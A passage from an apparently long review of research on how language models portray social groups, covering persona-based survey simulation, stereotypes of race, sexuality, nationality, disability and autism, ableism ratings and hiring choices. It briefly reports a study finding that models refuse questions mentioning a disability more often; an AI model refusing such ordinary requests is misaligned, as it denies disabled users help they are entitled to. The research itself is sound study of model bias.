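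They also object to the persona prompt itself, because it treats identity as fixed and as an explanation for what a person thinks. In replies to a friend's social media post, GPT-4 opened with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey" when prompted to answer as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when prompted to answer as a White man. The objection would still apply if the answers were more varied, since the prompt would still make the label the reason that the personas' answers differ.

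The researchers consider substituting models for people most harmful when only members of the group are qualified to answer, as with the question about life in America, and least harmful for annotation, where they found no misportrayal. They accept that a simulation may be useful for piloting a study, or when the questions would distress real participants. But they argue that replacing people would exclude them from decisions they ought to take part in, even if the models became perfectly accurate.

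### Stereotypes and sameness in the models of 2023

Two earlier studies found related faults in how models wrote about race and gender. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) collected 2,700 descriptions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." It compared some of these with descriptions by Black and White Americans, who had described themselves both as they were and as if they were of the other race. The models' descriptions contained a higher rate of stereotyped words than the human ones. Among the human texts, those by people imagining that they were Black contained the most stereotypes, so human outsiders exaggerate too.

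Nearly all the stereotyped words the models used were flattering, such as "tall" and "athletic" for Black men. A fixed list of such words was a poor test, because GPT-3.5 used more of the words associated with Black people for its White characters than for its Black ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for any words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for White people or men. GPT-4 gave an Asian woman almond-shaped eyes and a "petite frame", while a White man had pale skin that sometimes reddened in the sun. A simple classifier could identify the group in a GPT-4 description 96 per cent of the time, even with explicit mentions of race and gender removed.

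*Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) tested whether a model wrote more repetitively about some groups than others. In July 2023, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 short texts, including stories and biographies, about American men and women of four racial or ethnic groups. They measured how similar each text was to others written from the same prompt. Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference from White Americans was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.04.

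Psychologists have found that people also tend to see lower-status groups as more alike, and the model may have learned this from human writing. But Lee and colleagues measured similarity with another language model, BERT, and a follow-up, *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), warns that models of this type may have introduced their own bias into the measurements. The original finding held on six other measures, but all six relied on models of the same type.

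### Race and religion in newer models

Most newer tests compare models with surveys. They can measure how far a model's answers are from a group's, but not whether the model errs in the same direction as outsiders, because nobody collected outsiders' imitations of the group for comparison.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on surveys that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. For each question, a model divided 1,000 imaginary members of a group among the possible answers. When the prompt contained a single label, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, made the effects of gender and political party nearly twice as large as they really were. It got the average size of the effects of race and religion about right. The doubling that Grief-Albert and colleagues found, mostly among political groups, may therefore not apply to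 race.

An accurate average can still hide large errors on particular questions. On a question about job worries, 23 per cent of Hispanic Americans' answers would have had to change to match the general public's, but GPT-4o-mini gave exactly the same answers for simulated Hispanic Americans as for the simulated public.

Models did worse at combining two labels. Suppose a model chooses "not sure" too often for Black people and "strongly agree" too often for Republicans. If it used both labels, its answers for Black Republicans should show both errors. If it ignored one label, they should show only the other label's error. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that a single label's errors were the better match in 75 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Because chance affects this test, they calculated that GPT-4o-mini would score about 40 per cent if it combined labels perfectly and about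 84 per cent if it always ignored one. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 78 per cent, and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

The labels that models dropped often had a strong influence on real opinion. Religion had the strongest influence in most of the surveys, and race had the strongest influence on views about crime and the economy, but models kept both less often than their influence warranted. GPT-4o-mini under-used labels such as "Black", "Hispanic", "Jewish" and "atheist" by 19 to 23 percentage points and over-used "White" by 16. GPT-5.5 neglected race somewhat less than older models did, while Claude Sonnet 5 neglected it as much as the older models. The researchers tested these two models on only two of the 15 surveys.

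GPT-5.5's answers were still much more accurate overall, with errors about a third smaller than GPT-4o-mini's. Dropping a label also reduces accuracy only slightly at present, because errors on the single labels are so large that adding the labels' effects together helps no more than ignoring one. With real survey data, however, adding how far Black Americans and Republicans each differ from the public would usually give a far better estimate for Black Republicans than GPT-4o-mini does.

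Other tests suggest that demographic labels often have little effect on models' answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a persona's entire demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error, and race was among the labels with the least effect. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two open models on more than 70,000 pairs of an American respondent and a survey question. Detailed personas did not clearly improve the answers overall. Answers to most questions hardly changed, and the distortions disproportionately affected a few questions and under-represented groups.

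Rennard and Xypolopoulos challenge part of the case for flattening. In their data, simulated answers within a group varied more than real ones, so they conclude that models flatten differences between groups but not within them. But they mainly asked a model to estimate how 1,000 people would answer, whereas Wang and colleagues collected answers one at a time. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that models perform very differently on these two tasks, and argue that much of the disagreement among studies comes from treating the tasks as the same.

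### Sexuality

A model can also misrepresent a group by bringing up a person's identity when nobody asked about it. Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Unequal Voices*, had models play people of different genders and sexualities in everyday situations. In Gemma 3's replies to a friend's question about the holidays, a cis man (a man who is not transgender) planned a small gathering at his parents' house, while a gay man complained that his family did not understand him and that an aunt had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend".

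Many gay men could tell such a story, so the reply is not wrong in itself. The researchers therefore generated 100 replies to each prompt and compared their topics. They tested Gemma 3, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5 (2026). Queer personas talked more about pronouns, discrimination and conflict over identity, even at work or with a landlord. In simulated medical appointments, conversations with queer patients turned disproportionately to sexual health or gender transition, while other patients discussed a wider range of complaints. Patients report the same problem with real doctors, and some call it "trans broken arm syndrome".

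Letters of recommendation differed much less, perhaps because they have a conventional form and concern a student's work. Ghosal and colleagues compared personas with each other, not with real queer people talking to friends or landlords. Their results therefore show that the models treat these personas differently, but not whether the models overstate how often queer people bring up their identity.

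Models also reproduce plainly negative views. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025), people and models answered survey questions about how society sees various groups, and both gave more negative stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities. The models also produced stereotypes in creative writing, even though they weren't asked for society's opinion.

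### Nationality

A model that gives a country's typical answer may be reproducing what people there think, or only what others say about them. Chuyao Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, points out that the two are hard to tell apart from the answers alone. People largely agree about what each nation's people are like, for example, but research has found that these shared impressions don't match the nations' average personalities.

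Chuyao Wang, who was not involved in the 2023 experiment, tested two small models from 2024, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on 42 survey questions in 30 European countries. In one experiment, when Qwen received only each respondent's sex and age, its country averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a typical correlation of -0.03. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52, but adding details such as education, income and politics did not consistently improve the results. Qwen's answers seemed to reflect a single general picture of each country, which facts about the individual did not change.

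Even the ranking of countries depended on the form of the question. When the prompt gave a scale only as numbers, Qwen put countries in reverse order on some questions, apparently because it treated the wrong end as "more". Labelling the ends in words corrected this. An average of the neighbouring countries' real results estimated a country's opinions more accurately than either model did.

Larger and newer models can do much better at predicting groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked them how a group defined by characteristics such as age, sex, education and region had answered. In a sample with 382 real differences between a group and its country, the two models got the direction right 79 to 83 per cent of the time, counting an answer left at the national figure as half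 right. Guessing would score about 50. When the models moved away from the national figure, they were right 87 to 88 per cent of the time.

Their estimates were also close to the real figures. On a separate set of recent surveys, matching the real results would have meant changing less than 4 per cent of the answers in Claude's estimates, compared with 5 per cent if every group were assumed to answer like the nation as a whole. Imam founded a company that sells a competing model, so there is little reason to suspect bias in Claude's favour. But Claude was given the correct national figure to start from, and a simple statistical method got 77 per cent of the directions right. The test also provides little evidence about racial, religious or sexual minorities, and the models estimated how groups would answer instead of speaking as their members.

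A model can predict a group's views well without predicting those of its individual members. Chuyao Wang's models almost entirely failed to predict which respondents within a country held which views. More personal information does not necessarily solve this. *Who are you?* (2026) describes research that built "digital twins", simulations of particular people, from more than 500 survey answers each. The twins' answers to new questions correlated weakly (0.20) with those of the people they copied, and were only modestly better than those of a model given no information about the person.

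Interviews have given more encouraging results. In earlier work that Imam cites, simulations built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people matched their answers to a standard survey 85 per cent as consistently as the people matched their own answers when they took it twice. This figure isn't comparable with a correlation, because a simulation can match many answers by giving the common one, whereas a high correlation requires it to capture how a person differs from others. Still, the interviews gave the model a long account in each person's own words, which no group label contains.

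## How do models describe disabled people?

Most of the evidence about disability comes from stories, social media posts, ratings of offensive remarks and hiring decisions rather than opinion surveys. The tests cover models from about 2018 to 2025, and the typical fault changed over that time. Early models linked disability with sadness and failure, while later ones often portray disabled people as proud, grateful and resilient.

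### What disabled participants found in 2023

In *I wouldn't say offensive but* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues ran 19 online focus groups in which a total of 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot built on a language model. Sessions opened with prompts such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities completing a task". The participants then asked their own follow-up questions and discussed the chatbot's replies.

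The stories covered a narrow range of disabilities. When the prompt didn't name one, the characters most often used wheelchairs or had missing limbs. One group asked about invisible disabilities and got a story about a girl with no arms or legs. Participants guessed that the wheelchair was so common because it is the usual symbol for disability on signs.

The characters rarely managed on their own. In one story, a man in a wheelchair cannot cross the street because there is no ramp, so a little girl carries him. In others, friends lift people out of their wheelchairs, which participants saw as a violation of consent. One wheelchair user said strangers in grocery shops push his chair out of their way without asking.

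Many characters were sad and lonely until something cured them. In one story, a man with no legs, tired of people laughing at him, becomes a comedian and earns enough to buy two new legs. One participant connected such plots with the medical model of disability, which treats disability as a fault in the person that needs fixing. The social model attributes much of the problem to the person's surroundings, such as a missing ramp.

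Some stories were flattering instead. Characters were the best at their jobs for no stated reason, or won praise for everyday tasks. Participants called this inspiration porn. Other stories were wrong. In one, Tom could not play basketball with his friends because he used a wheelchair, although wheelchair basketball is an established sport.

Participants rarely called any of this offensive. A typical comment was "I wouldn't say offensive. I would say it broke my brain." They proposed 33 other terms for rating the replies, including "dehumanizing" and "assumptive". Automatic tests at the time mostly measured toxicity, meaning rude or hateful language, and the story about the little girl contains none.

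Gadiraju and colleagues did not collect stories about non-disabled people, so their study can't show how much of the stories' gloom was specific to disability. A story usually needs an obstacle, and their prompts made disability the most obvious one. Many participants also thought the chatbot compared well with others they had used. But the focus groups do show which kinds of output disabled readers recognise as stereotypes, including some that contain nothing rude.

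### Model posts and Reddit posts

Bombieri and colleagues tested whether later models produce purely flattering portrayals, which they call "positive idealisation". They used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B, all small or inexpensive models. Each prompt asked the model to imagine being a certain person and write a social media post introducing themselves and doing one other thing, such as sharing the emotions they had felt that day. The six personas were a person with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. Pairing each persona with six activities made 36 prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times, producing 360 posts per model.

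For comparison, the researchers collected about 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums. One forum was about disability in general and the others were about the five specific conditions. The researchers kept only posts in which the writer used the first person and mentioned their own disability.

They then used software that scores a text's sentiment from its words. It rated between 96.4 per cent (Gemini) and 99.7 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) of each model's posts as positive, and 53 per cent of the Reddit posts as negative. A separate program detected moderate or severe signs of depression in about 47 per cent of the Reddit posts, 4 per cent of Gemini's posts, a single Mixtral post and none of GPT-4o-mini's.

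The vocabulary differed just as sharply. Among words with an emotional association, "share", "community", "unique" and "inclusion" were most typical of the models, while "job", "pain", "school" and "money" were among the most typical of Reddit. GPT-4o-mini, writing as a blind person, produced "I'm a proud member of the blind community". A blind Reddit user recalled hating every other blind pupil at school and later realising that they had really hated themselves. The models' posts also tended to follow one plot, from difficulty through growth to acceptance, whereas many Reddit posts described exhaustion that had not led to anything.

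The researchers also had each model write 360 posts as "a person", with no mention of disability. These posts contained more words about careers, adventures, food and entertainment than the posts by disabled personas, which had more about inclusion, advocacy and strength, with words such as "proud", "victory" and "determined".

### What the Reddit comparison can support

About 16 per cent of the Reddit posts (204) came from a forum about depression, which could have raised the shares that were negative or showed signs of depression. But one in six of the models' posts was also by a persona with depression, so the two collections match in this respect. The paper gives no separate figures for each forum, but its totals limit how much this one could have affected the results. Even if all 204 posts were negative and showed signs of depression, at least 44 per cent of the remaining Reddit posts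 would still be negative and at least 36 per cent would show signs of depression.

A more serious problem is that somebody who has just lost their benefits has more reason to write to a disability forum than somebody whose week has gone well. The Reddit sample is therefore probably gloomier than disabled people's lives in general. Bombieri and colleagues point out that the forums describe themselves as places to share experiences and make friends, and are not explicitly meant for venting, but "advice" and "vent" were both among the words that distinguished the Reddit posts from the models' text.

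The models were also introducing themselves, as the prompt asked, while the Reddit users mostly were not. People who introduce themselves to strangers are usually cheerful.

When the models wrote posts as "a person" for the same task, those posts were also almost all positive and showed almost no signs of depression, so most of the cheerfulness has nothing to do with disability. In all three models, the disabled personas' posts had a slightly larger share of words linked to sadness, and a smaller share linked to joy, than the posts by "a person". The researchers acknowledge that they did not collect Reddit posts by non-disabled people as a limitation, so it is unknown whether the gap between models and Reddit would be smaller for them.

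The sentiment scores also fail to capture some of what the models wrote. "Frustration", "overwhelming" and "sadness" were more typical of the models' posts than of the Reddit ones. The models mentioned hardship, but in general terms and usually before a hopeful ending. Even so, GPT-4o-mini wrote 60 posts as a person with depression, and the software detected no sign of depression in any of them. This is hard to explain by the task alone, and it is the study's best evidence that a model can leave out the difficult part of a condition.

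The finding about careers and entertainment is more reliable than the one about sentiment because it compares posts of the same kind, but it partly reflects the prompts. One of the six activities for disabled personas was to share experiences related to their disability, so some of those posts had to be about it. Some of the distinctive words also repeat the prompt. The corresponding activity for "a person" was to share experiences related to "your status", and the researchers then counted "status" as a word about work. But "career", "profession" and "productivity" were not in any prompt. Disabled Reddit users also wrote a great deal about work, often about not having any, and "job" was the emotional word that best distinguished their posts from the models'.

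### How pity gave way to praise

Bombieri and colleagues describe studies of two earlier models, BERT (released in 2018) and GPT-2 (2019), which gave more negative or toxic scores to sentences containing words related to disability. The chatbot of 2023 produced both pity and praise. Bombieri and colleagues also discuss a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally wrote more positively about disability than earlier models had. Li and colleagues warned that this positivity could turn into inspiration porn.

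Two stories written to similar prompts illustrate the change. For *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) gave GPT-4o an adapted version of the prompt that had produced the story of the man carried across the street. In one of the new stories, a blind woman called Emily makes coffee by herself and feels "a sense of accomplishment". Nobody rescues Emily, but a third of the disabled participants who assessed the line objected to it, for reasons that included excessive praise and low expectations of a blind person's life. The researchers had kept generating stories until disabled volunteers found something wrong with them, so the example illustrates the newer fault but can't show how common it is.

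Bombieri and colleagues plausibly blame the safeguards added in post-training, but their experiment doesn't test this, because all three models had been through post-training and the researchers did not compare them with base versions. If reviewers generally preferred upbeat answers, the models would produce the same cheerful posts without any rule about disability. That would also explain why the posts by "a person" were so happy.

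The older associations have not disappeared. In 2025, two of the same researchers had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and two open models fill in demographic questionnaires as disabled people. The profiles had less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. Some of these differences may reflect real averages, but a model can describe a disabled persona as proud and fulfilled in a social media post and as poor and dissatisfied in a questionnaire.

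### Rating insults and compliments

Ableism is prejudice or discrimination against disabled people, based on the belief that non-disabled ways of being are better. Websites use software to find and remove abusive comments, so it matters whether that software recognises ableism. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 200 comments, mostly from social media, and classed 175 of them as ableist. They had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models rate the comments from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism. The table gives the average scores.

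| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Three of the models rated the ableist comments as significantly less toxic than disabled people did, and Llama came close to the disabled raters. Three older-style toxicity classifiers, programs that only score text for abuse, did much worse, with averages between 3.3 and 4.0. When the models rated the comments for ableism instead, only Gemini scored them lower than disabled people did, and Claude scored them significantly higher. The models therefore rated most of the comments as ableist, but rated ableism as less toxic than disabled people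 did.

The largest disagreements included remarks phrased as compliments. Disabled raters gave "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" an average toxicity score of 8.4, and Gemini gave it 2.6. Software that rates such praise as harmless will also fail to flag it in a model's output.

Claude and Llama overestimated the ableism in comments that were not ableist. One comment said that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur and hurts them. Claude gave it 6.6 for ableism, while disabled raters gave it 1.3. A website that relied on Claude's score might delete a disabled person's complaint about abuse.

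The models also explained their ratings. Another 40 disabled people assessed a selection of these explanations and found them generic, clinical and judgemental. One disabled participant described the models' approach as "condemnation with no explanation". In response to the claim that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light, Claude wrote of "a fundamental misunderstanding of disability", which would fit almost any ableist remark. Another participant explained that many legally blind people have some sight.

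Part of the gap may come from the method. Phutane and colleagues gave the human raters definitions of toxicity and ableism but gave the models none. The disabled participants' explanations averaged 35 words and GPT-4's averaged 12, so the participants had more room for detail. The people who criticised the models' explanations also had no human explanations to compare them with.

### The same remarks in India

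Disabled people interpret these remarks differently. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) compared how 130 disabled Americans and 45 disabled Indians rated 100 of the comments on a scale from 0 to 10. They tested eight models, four American (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1) and four Indian (Nanda, Krutrim, Gajendra and Airavata).

On average, the Indian participants rated the ableist comments as slightly more ableist than the Americans did (6.97 against 6.47), but the two groups differed widely on particular comments. The Americans rated "It's amazing how positive you are!" 5.28, while the Indians rated it 1.63. Many Americans found such praise condescending, whereas the Indians generally took it as sincere encouragement. One Indian participant wrote that life is harder for disabled people and "It's nice to get recognition for it." The Indians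 rated "Are you sure your partner loves you?" 8.13 because it can make a disabled person fear being a burden. The Americans rated it only 0.67 because they thought it was rude but could apply to anybody.

These answers complicate the case against positive idealisation, because the criticism that praise for ordinary achievements is demeaning comes largely from American and European disability activism, and the American models have learned it. They rated a remark about finding a disability charity event motivating at 6.2 on average, close to the 5.8 from disabled Americans and far from the 2.8 from disabled Indians. Claude and GPT-4o labelled the remark inspiration porn.

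All four American models rated the ableist comments as more ableist than either group of people, with averages from 7.6 for Llama to 9.3 for Gemini. In the earlier study, an older Gemini model had given the lowest score of the four. The two studies used slightly different comments and scales, so the size of the change is uncertain, but a model can evidently go from underrating ableism to overrating it between versions.

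Phutane and Vashistha's conclusion that Indian models underrate harm is true of Airavata, which averaged 4.0 for ableism, and of most of the Indian models' toxicity scores. But Nanda (7.04) and Gajendra (6.98) almost exactly matched the Indian participants' average for ableism. Despite its accurate average, Gajendra showed poor judgement when it agreed with a comment that autism is not a disability, which Indian participants strongly rejected.

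The American models gave lower toxicity ratings in Hindi than in English. For example, they rated "What is wrong with you?" 8.3 on average in English and 3.2 in Hindi. The Hindi version is closer to asking what somebody's trouble is, so translation may explain some of that difference. However, Indian participants' ratings across the whole set did not differ significantly between the two languages.

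Hindi has formal and informal words for "you". Disabled participants often read the informal version of a personal remark as coming from a friend, and found it kinder. Several models treated the informal version as disrespectful and rated it as more harmful. Telling the models that the person lived in India did not significantly change most models' scores.

A sample of 45 people cannot represent disabled Indians. The researchers recruited the people who rated English comments through a survey website, and those who rated Hindi comments through personal contacts, social media and disability organisations. Some of the differences between languages may therefore come from who answered. Still, the disagreements with Americans are too large, and the reasons for them too consistent, to dismiss. They mean that disabled people do not share a single view that a model could be expected to match.

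### When disabled readers preferred the model

The 2026 study that produced the story about Emily came to a more favourable conclusion about a model's judgement. Smith and colleagues had GPT-4o write stories about disabled people, covering seven kinds of disability. They recruited 110 people with matching disabilities to mark ableist phrases, explain what was wrong and suggest replacements. GPT-4o did the same for each story. More than a hundred other disabled people then assessed both sets of notes, believing that a model had written both.

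Participants agreed with the human notes and GPT-4o's notes equally often, about 72 per cent of the time. The human notes were slightly better at identifying ableist phrases for six of the seven stories, and GPT-4o's were better at correcting them for six of the seven. Overall, 44 per cent of participants preferred GPT-4o's notes, 23 per cent preferred the human ones and 33 per cent had no preference.

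GPT-4o's notes were cautious and neatly arranged, with phrases such as "may reinforce stereotypes" and small changes to the wording. The people who wrote notes used terms such as "infantilization" and rewrote scenes more boldly. In one story, colleagues gather to admire a software developer's work. In the human version, she offers to teach them how to fix the problem themselves.

The human notes differed somewhat from what disabled people would have written freely. The instructions told them to sound like a spell checker and to avoid the word "I" and personal stories, which removed much of what participants in the study by Phutane and colleagues had found missing from the models' explanations. The researchers then merged several people's answers into one set of notes for each story. GPT-4o drafted each merged explanation and correction, and the researchers edited the drafts line by line to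 restore the participants' wording. The researchers therefore compared GPT-4o's own notes with merged human notes that GPT-4o had helped to condense.

The result still has some value because readers compared the two versions without knowing which was which, and the earlier study had no such comparison. The participants had university degrees and some training on diversity or disability, so they were probably demanding readers. Most likely, GPT-4o could explain ableism acceptably when it had a whole story and room to write, even though models' numerical ratings of single remarks were unreliable.

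The people who marked the stories also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.18 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.40 for the one about intellectual or learning disabilities. With so little agreement, a model cannot match every disabled reader's judgment, and an average rating doesn't show how much those readers differ.

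### Questions that involve a disability

Users are more likely to ask a model for information than for a story. *AccessEval*, a 2025 study by Panda and colleagues that Bombieri and colleagues summarise, compared answers to neutral questions with answers to versions that mentioned a disability. The answers about disability were more negative in tone, contained more stereotypes and factual errors, and were more often refusals. A model may therefore idealise disabled people when it plays one but still give worse answers to questions that mention a disability.

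Even tests of common sense can rest on the assumption that nobody is disabled. In *Common Sense or Ableism?*, Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) examined 900 questions from three standard tests. One question is what a light breakfast before work would avoid, and the official answer is a full stomach. But indigestion may be the better answer for a person with long COVID, which often affects digestion. Five of the researchers checked every question, and about 15 per cent drew an objection from at least one researcher with the disability concerned.

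They then told GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 that the person in each question was autistic, had impaired vision or had long COVID, and recorded whether the model changed its answer when it should. They averaged the success rates on questions where the answer should change and questions where it shouldn't, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. GPT-5 scored between 34 and 55 per cent, depending on the test and the disability, and the older models did no worse overall.

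These scores may reflect the marking as much as the models. For each disability, two of the researchers had personal experience of it, but they never both objected to more than 2 per cent of the questions in a test. The scoring counted an objection by either one as correct. If two people with the same disability seldom agree on when it changes the answer, a model has little chance of agreeing with both. The study is better evidence that the tests contain doubtful assumptions than that GPT-5 fails to notice them.

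### Choosing between job applicants

Hiring provides a more definite measure because the model has to pick somebody. A biased choice can also cause allocational harm, the loss of an opportunity, as well as representational harm. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on invented CVs for 177 American occupations. (This is not the Wang who ran the 2023 persona experiment.) Each CV stated the candidate's gender and race, and whether they reported a disability. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times. Because the researchers controlled every qualification, they could calculate how much each fact about a candidate affected the choice.

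On average, the 20 models with post-training chose disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than otherwise identical non-disabled ones. In 100 choices between two equally qualified people, they would choose the disabled candidate about 48 times and the other about 52 times. The same models favoured women by 13 per cent and Black candidates by 8 per cent. A few models, however, preferred disabled candidates.

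Human employers appear to discriminate far more. When researchers sent invented applications to real employers, disabled candidates received 41 per cent fewer positive responses. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the employers were deciding whether to reply to an applicant, while the models had to choose between two applicants. The experiments with employers also ran between 2005 and 2020 and covered several countries. But the difference is large enough to suggest that these models treat disabled applicants' CVs less unfairly than many employers have.

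In the ten models available both before and after post-training, the disadvantage for disabled candidates grew by 152 per cent, which implies a rise from about 3 per cent to about 8. Post-training also made the models respond more to other characteristics. The base models had almost ignored qualifications as well as disability, and chose nearly at random. Post-training increased the weight of every qualification by 235 to 352 per cent, so disability mattered less compared with education or experience than it had before. The weights for gender and race grew by about 400 per cent, in favour of women and Black candidates.

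Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for the reason in the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only models in the study whose training data are fully public. Among 110,295 examples about safety, 4.6 per cent mentioned disability, 5.1 per cent race and 5.8 per cent gender. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equality, where disability appeared 40 per cent less often than race and 34 per cent less often than gender. Developers may have given the models fewer examples of why disabled people deserve equal treatment. Nobody has yet retrained a model with more such examples to find out whether the disadvantage disappears.

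Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave models candidates with identical qualifications for jobs such as cashier and software developer. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer, so withholding this information may not protect a disabled applicant. Employers often collect it to support diversity programmes, but passing it to a model could disadvantage the people those programmes are meant to help.

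A count of who gets the job also leaves out how a model describes the candidates. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) examined the text that six models produced in 2,820 hiring scenarios. They measured whether it presented disabled people as inspirational, treated them as superhuman or tokenised them, which means valuing them as symbols of their group. The scenarios also varied the candidates' gender, nationality and caste, the inherited social rank that still affects many Indians' prospects. Tokenism was among the harms that rose sharply when a disabled candidate also belonged to a marginalised gender or caste.

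## How do models picture autistic people?

Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate, interact with others and respond to sensations such as noise and bright light. Autistic people vary widely, from those who never speak to those who lecture for a living. Many prefer direct, literal language. Researchers usually call people without autism or a similar condition "neurotypical".

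The deficit account applies the medical model of disability to autism, treating autistic differences as missing skills. On this account, if an autistic student and a neurotypical one misunderstand each other, the autistic student lacks a skill, and the remedy is to train that student or ask the other to be patient. In 2012 Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, proposed an alternative called the double empathy problem, in which both students fail to understand an unfamiliar way of communicating. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) cites supporting research in which non-autistic people struggled to read autistic people's facial expressions and intentions.

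The two accounts differ most clearly over what happens when two autistic people talk to each other. If autism is a lack of social skill, they should have the most trouble, but if the trouble comes from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people, they should do fairly well. Neither account has to explain every difficulty, since a student who cannot think in a noisy room, for example, has that difficulty whoever else is there.

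Researchers who test models on autism mostly favour the double empathy account, and they often count signs of the deficit account in a model's output as bias. They also have reason to test autism separately from other disabilities. When Phutane and colleagues scored their hiring conversations for different kinds of ableism, the scores for autism and cerebral palsy were very different on several kinds, including the tendency to treat a candidate as superhuman.

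### Words associated with autism

Some tests use only single words. Brandsen and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of bias against neurodivergence-related terms in artificial intelligence language models*, examined 11 encoders, which represent words as lists of numbers, as in the Twitter study. They used the Word Embedding Association Test, which records an association with danger if "autistic" is closer to words for danger than a comparison term is.

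The researchers found generally high levels of bias when they averaged the results across encoders. The encoders associated words for autism, ADHD, schizophrenia and obsessive-compulsive disorder with danger, disease and badness. Medical writing could explain some of this, because "autism" appears near "disease" even in texts arguing that autism isn't one. But the researchers also found bias when they tested words for qualities regarded as autistic strengths. Encoders don't hold conversations, so these results can't show what a chatbot would write about an autistic person.

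### Choosing the autistic character

In *As an Autistic Person Myself*, Park, Min and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to invent three characters for a virtual town, each with a job, a personality and a daily routine. They then asked it to choose one of them to be autistic, explain its choice and revise the description if necessary. They repeated this 800 times.

When the options included both men and women, GPT-3.5 chose a man in 376 of 400 trials, or 94 per cent. Choosing according to a recent estimate of three autistic men for every autistic woman would have produced a man in about 73 per cent of them. The researchers note that the model's overall figure of 72 per cent (576 of 800 trials) is in line with that estimate, but half of those trials offered only men or only women. GPT-3.5 therefore greatly exaggerated a real difference, which may itself be partly due to doctors overlooking autistic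 women.

Jobs probably contributed, because GPT-3.5 tended to make the men software engineers or data analysts and the women nurses or pharmacists, and then treated a technical job as a sign of autism. Its explanation for choosing an engineer called Klaus was that he was already analytical and introverted.

The researchers read 200 of the explanations closely. In one revision, GPT-3.5 replaced "introverted" with "socially awkward". In another, it proposed adding "moments of sensory overload or meltdowns". Sensory sensitivity is common (the researchers cite a figure of 74 per cent of autistic people), but the model presented it as something that nearly always needed managing. It also wrote that a character called Tom "could still thrive" with proper support, which implies that he would not thrive without it.

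The same explanations praised autistic people's "unique perspective" and stressed the value of diversity. A few began "As an autistic person myself". The explanations often combined praise with a deficit in one sentence, as when a character's friendly nature "makes up for" his trouble with social cues, or when another is determined "not to let his autism hold him back".

Park and colleagues call this combination a "bias paradox", a term from feminist philosophy. Some feminist philosophers hold that all knowledge depends on the knower's social position, and that marginalised people see some things more accurately. The paradox is that if every view is partial, it is hard to justify preferring one. The researchers argue that developers face a similar problem when they try to add marginalised views to a model trained mostly on dominant ones, and that the model's output expresses both.

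The comparison is loose, because the philosophers' problem is how to justify a belief, whereas GPT-3.5's output was merely inconsistent. Pretraining on both medical leaflets and activists' blogs could produce the same inconsistency without post-training, and the researchers did not test the model before that stage. Their prompt also invited GPT-3.5 to describe how autism changes a person. Still, the examples show how a model can praise autistic people while relying on the deficit account, since success "despite" autism is only remarkable if autism normally prevents it.

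### A group project with one autistic student

The 2026 study, by much the same team, used a simulation instead of descriptions. GPT-4o-mini played four students, Alex, Ayesha, Maria and Wolfgang, who had one afternoon to agree on a topic and format for a group assignment and hand it in. Software kept a memory and a schedule for each student, and two students could start talking when they were near each other in the virtual building.

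In each run, the researchers added "autistic" to one student's list of traits, and the other three students knew about it. Each of the four students was autistic in 30 of the 120 runs, so differences in their personalities or subjects should largely cancel out. After each of the 890 conversations, GPT-4o-mini answered interview questions as each of the two students who took part.

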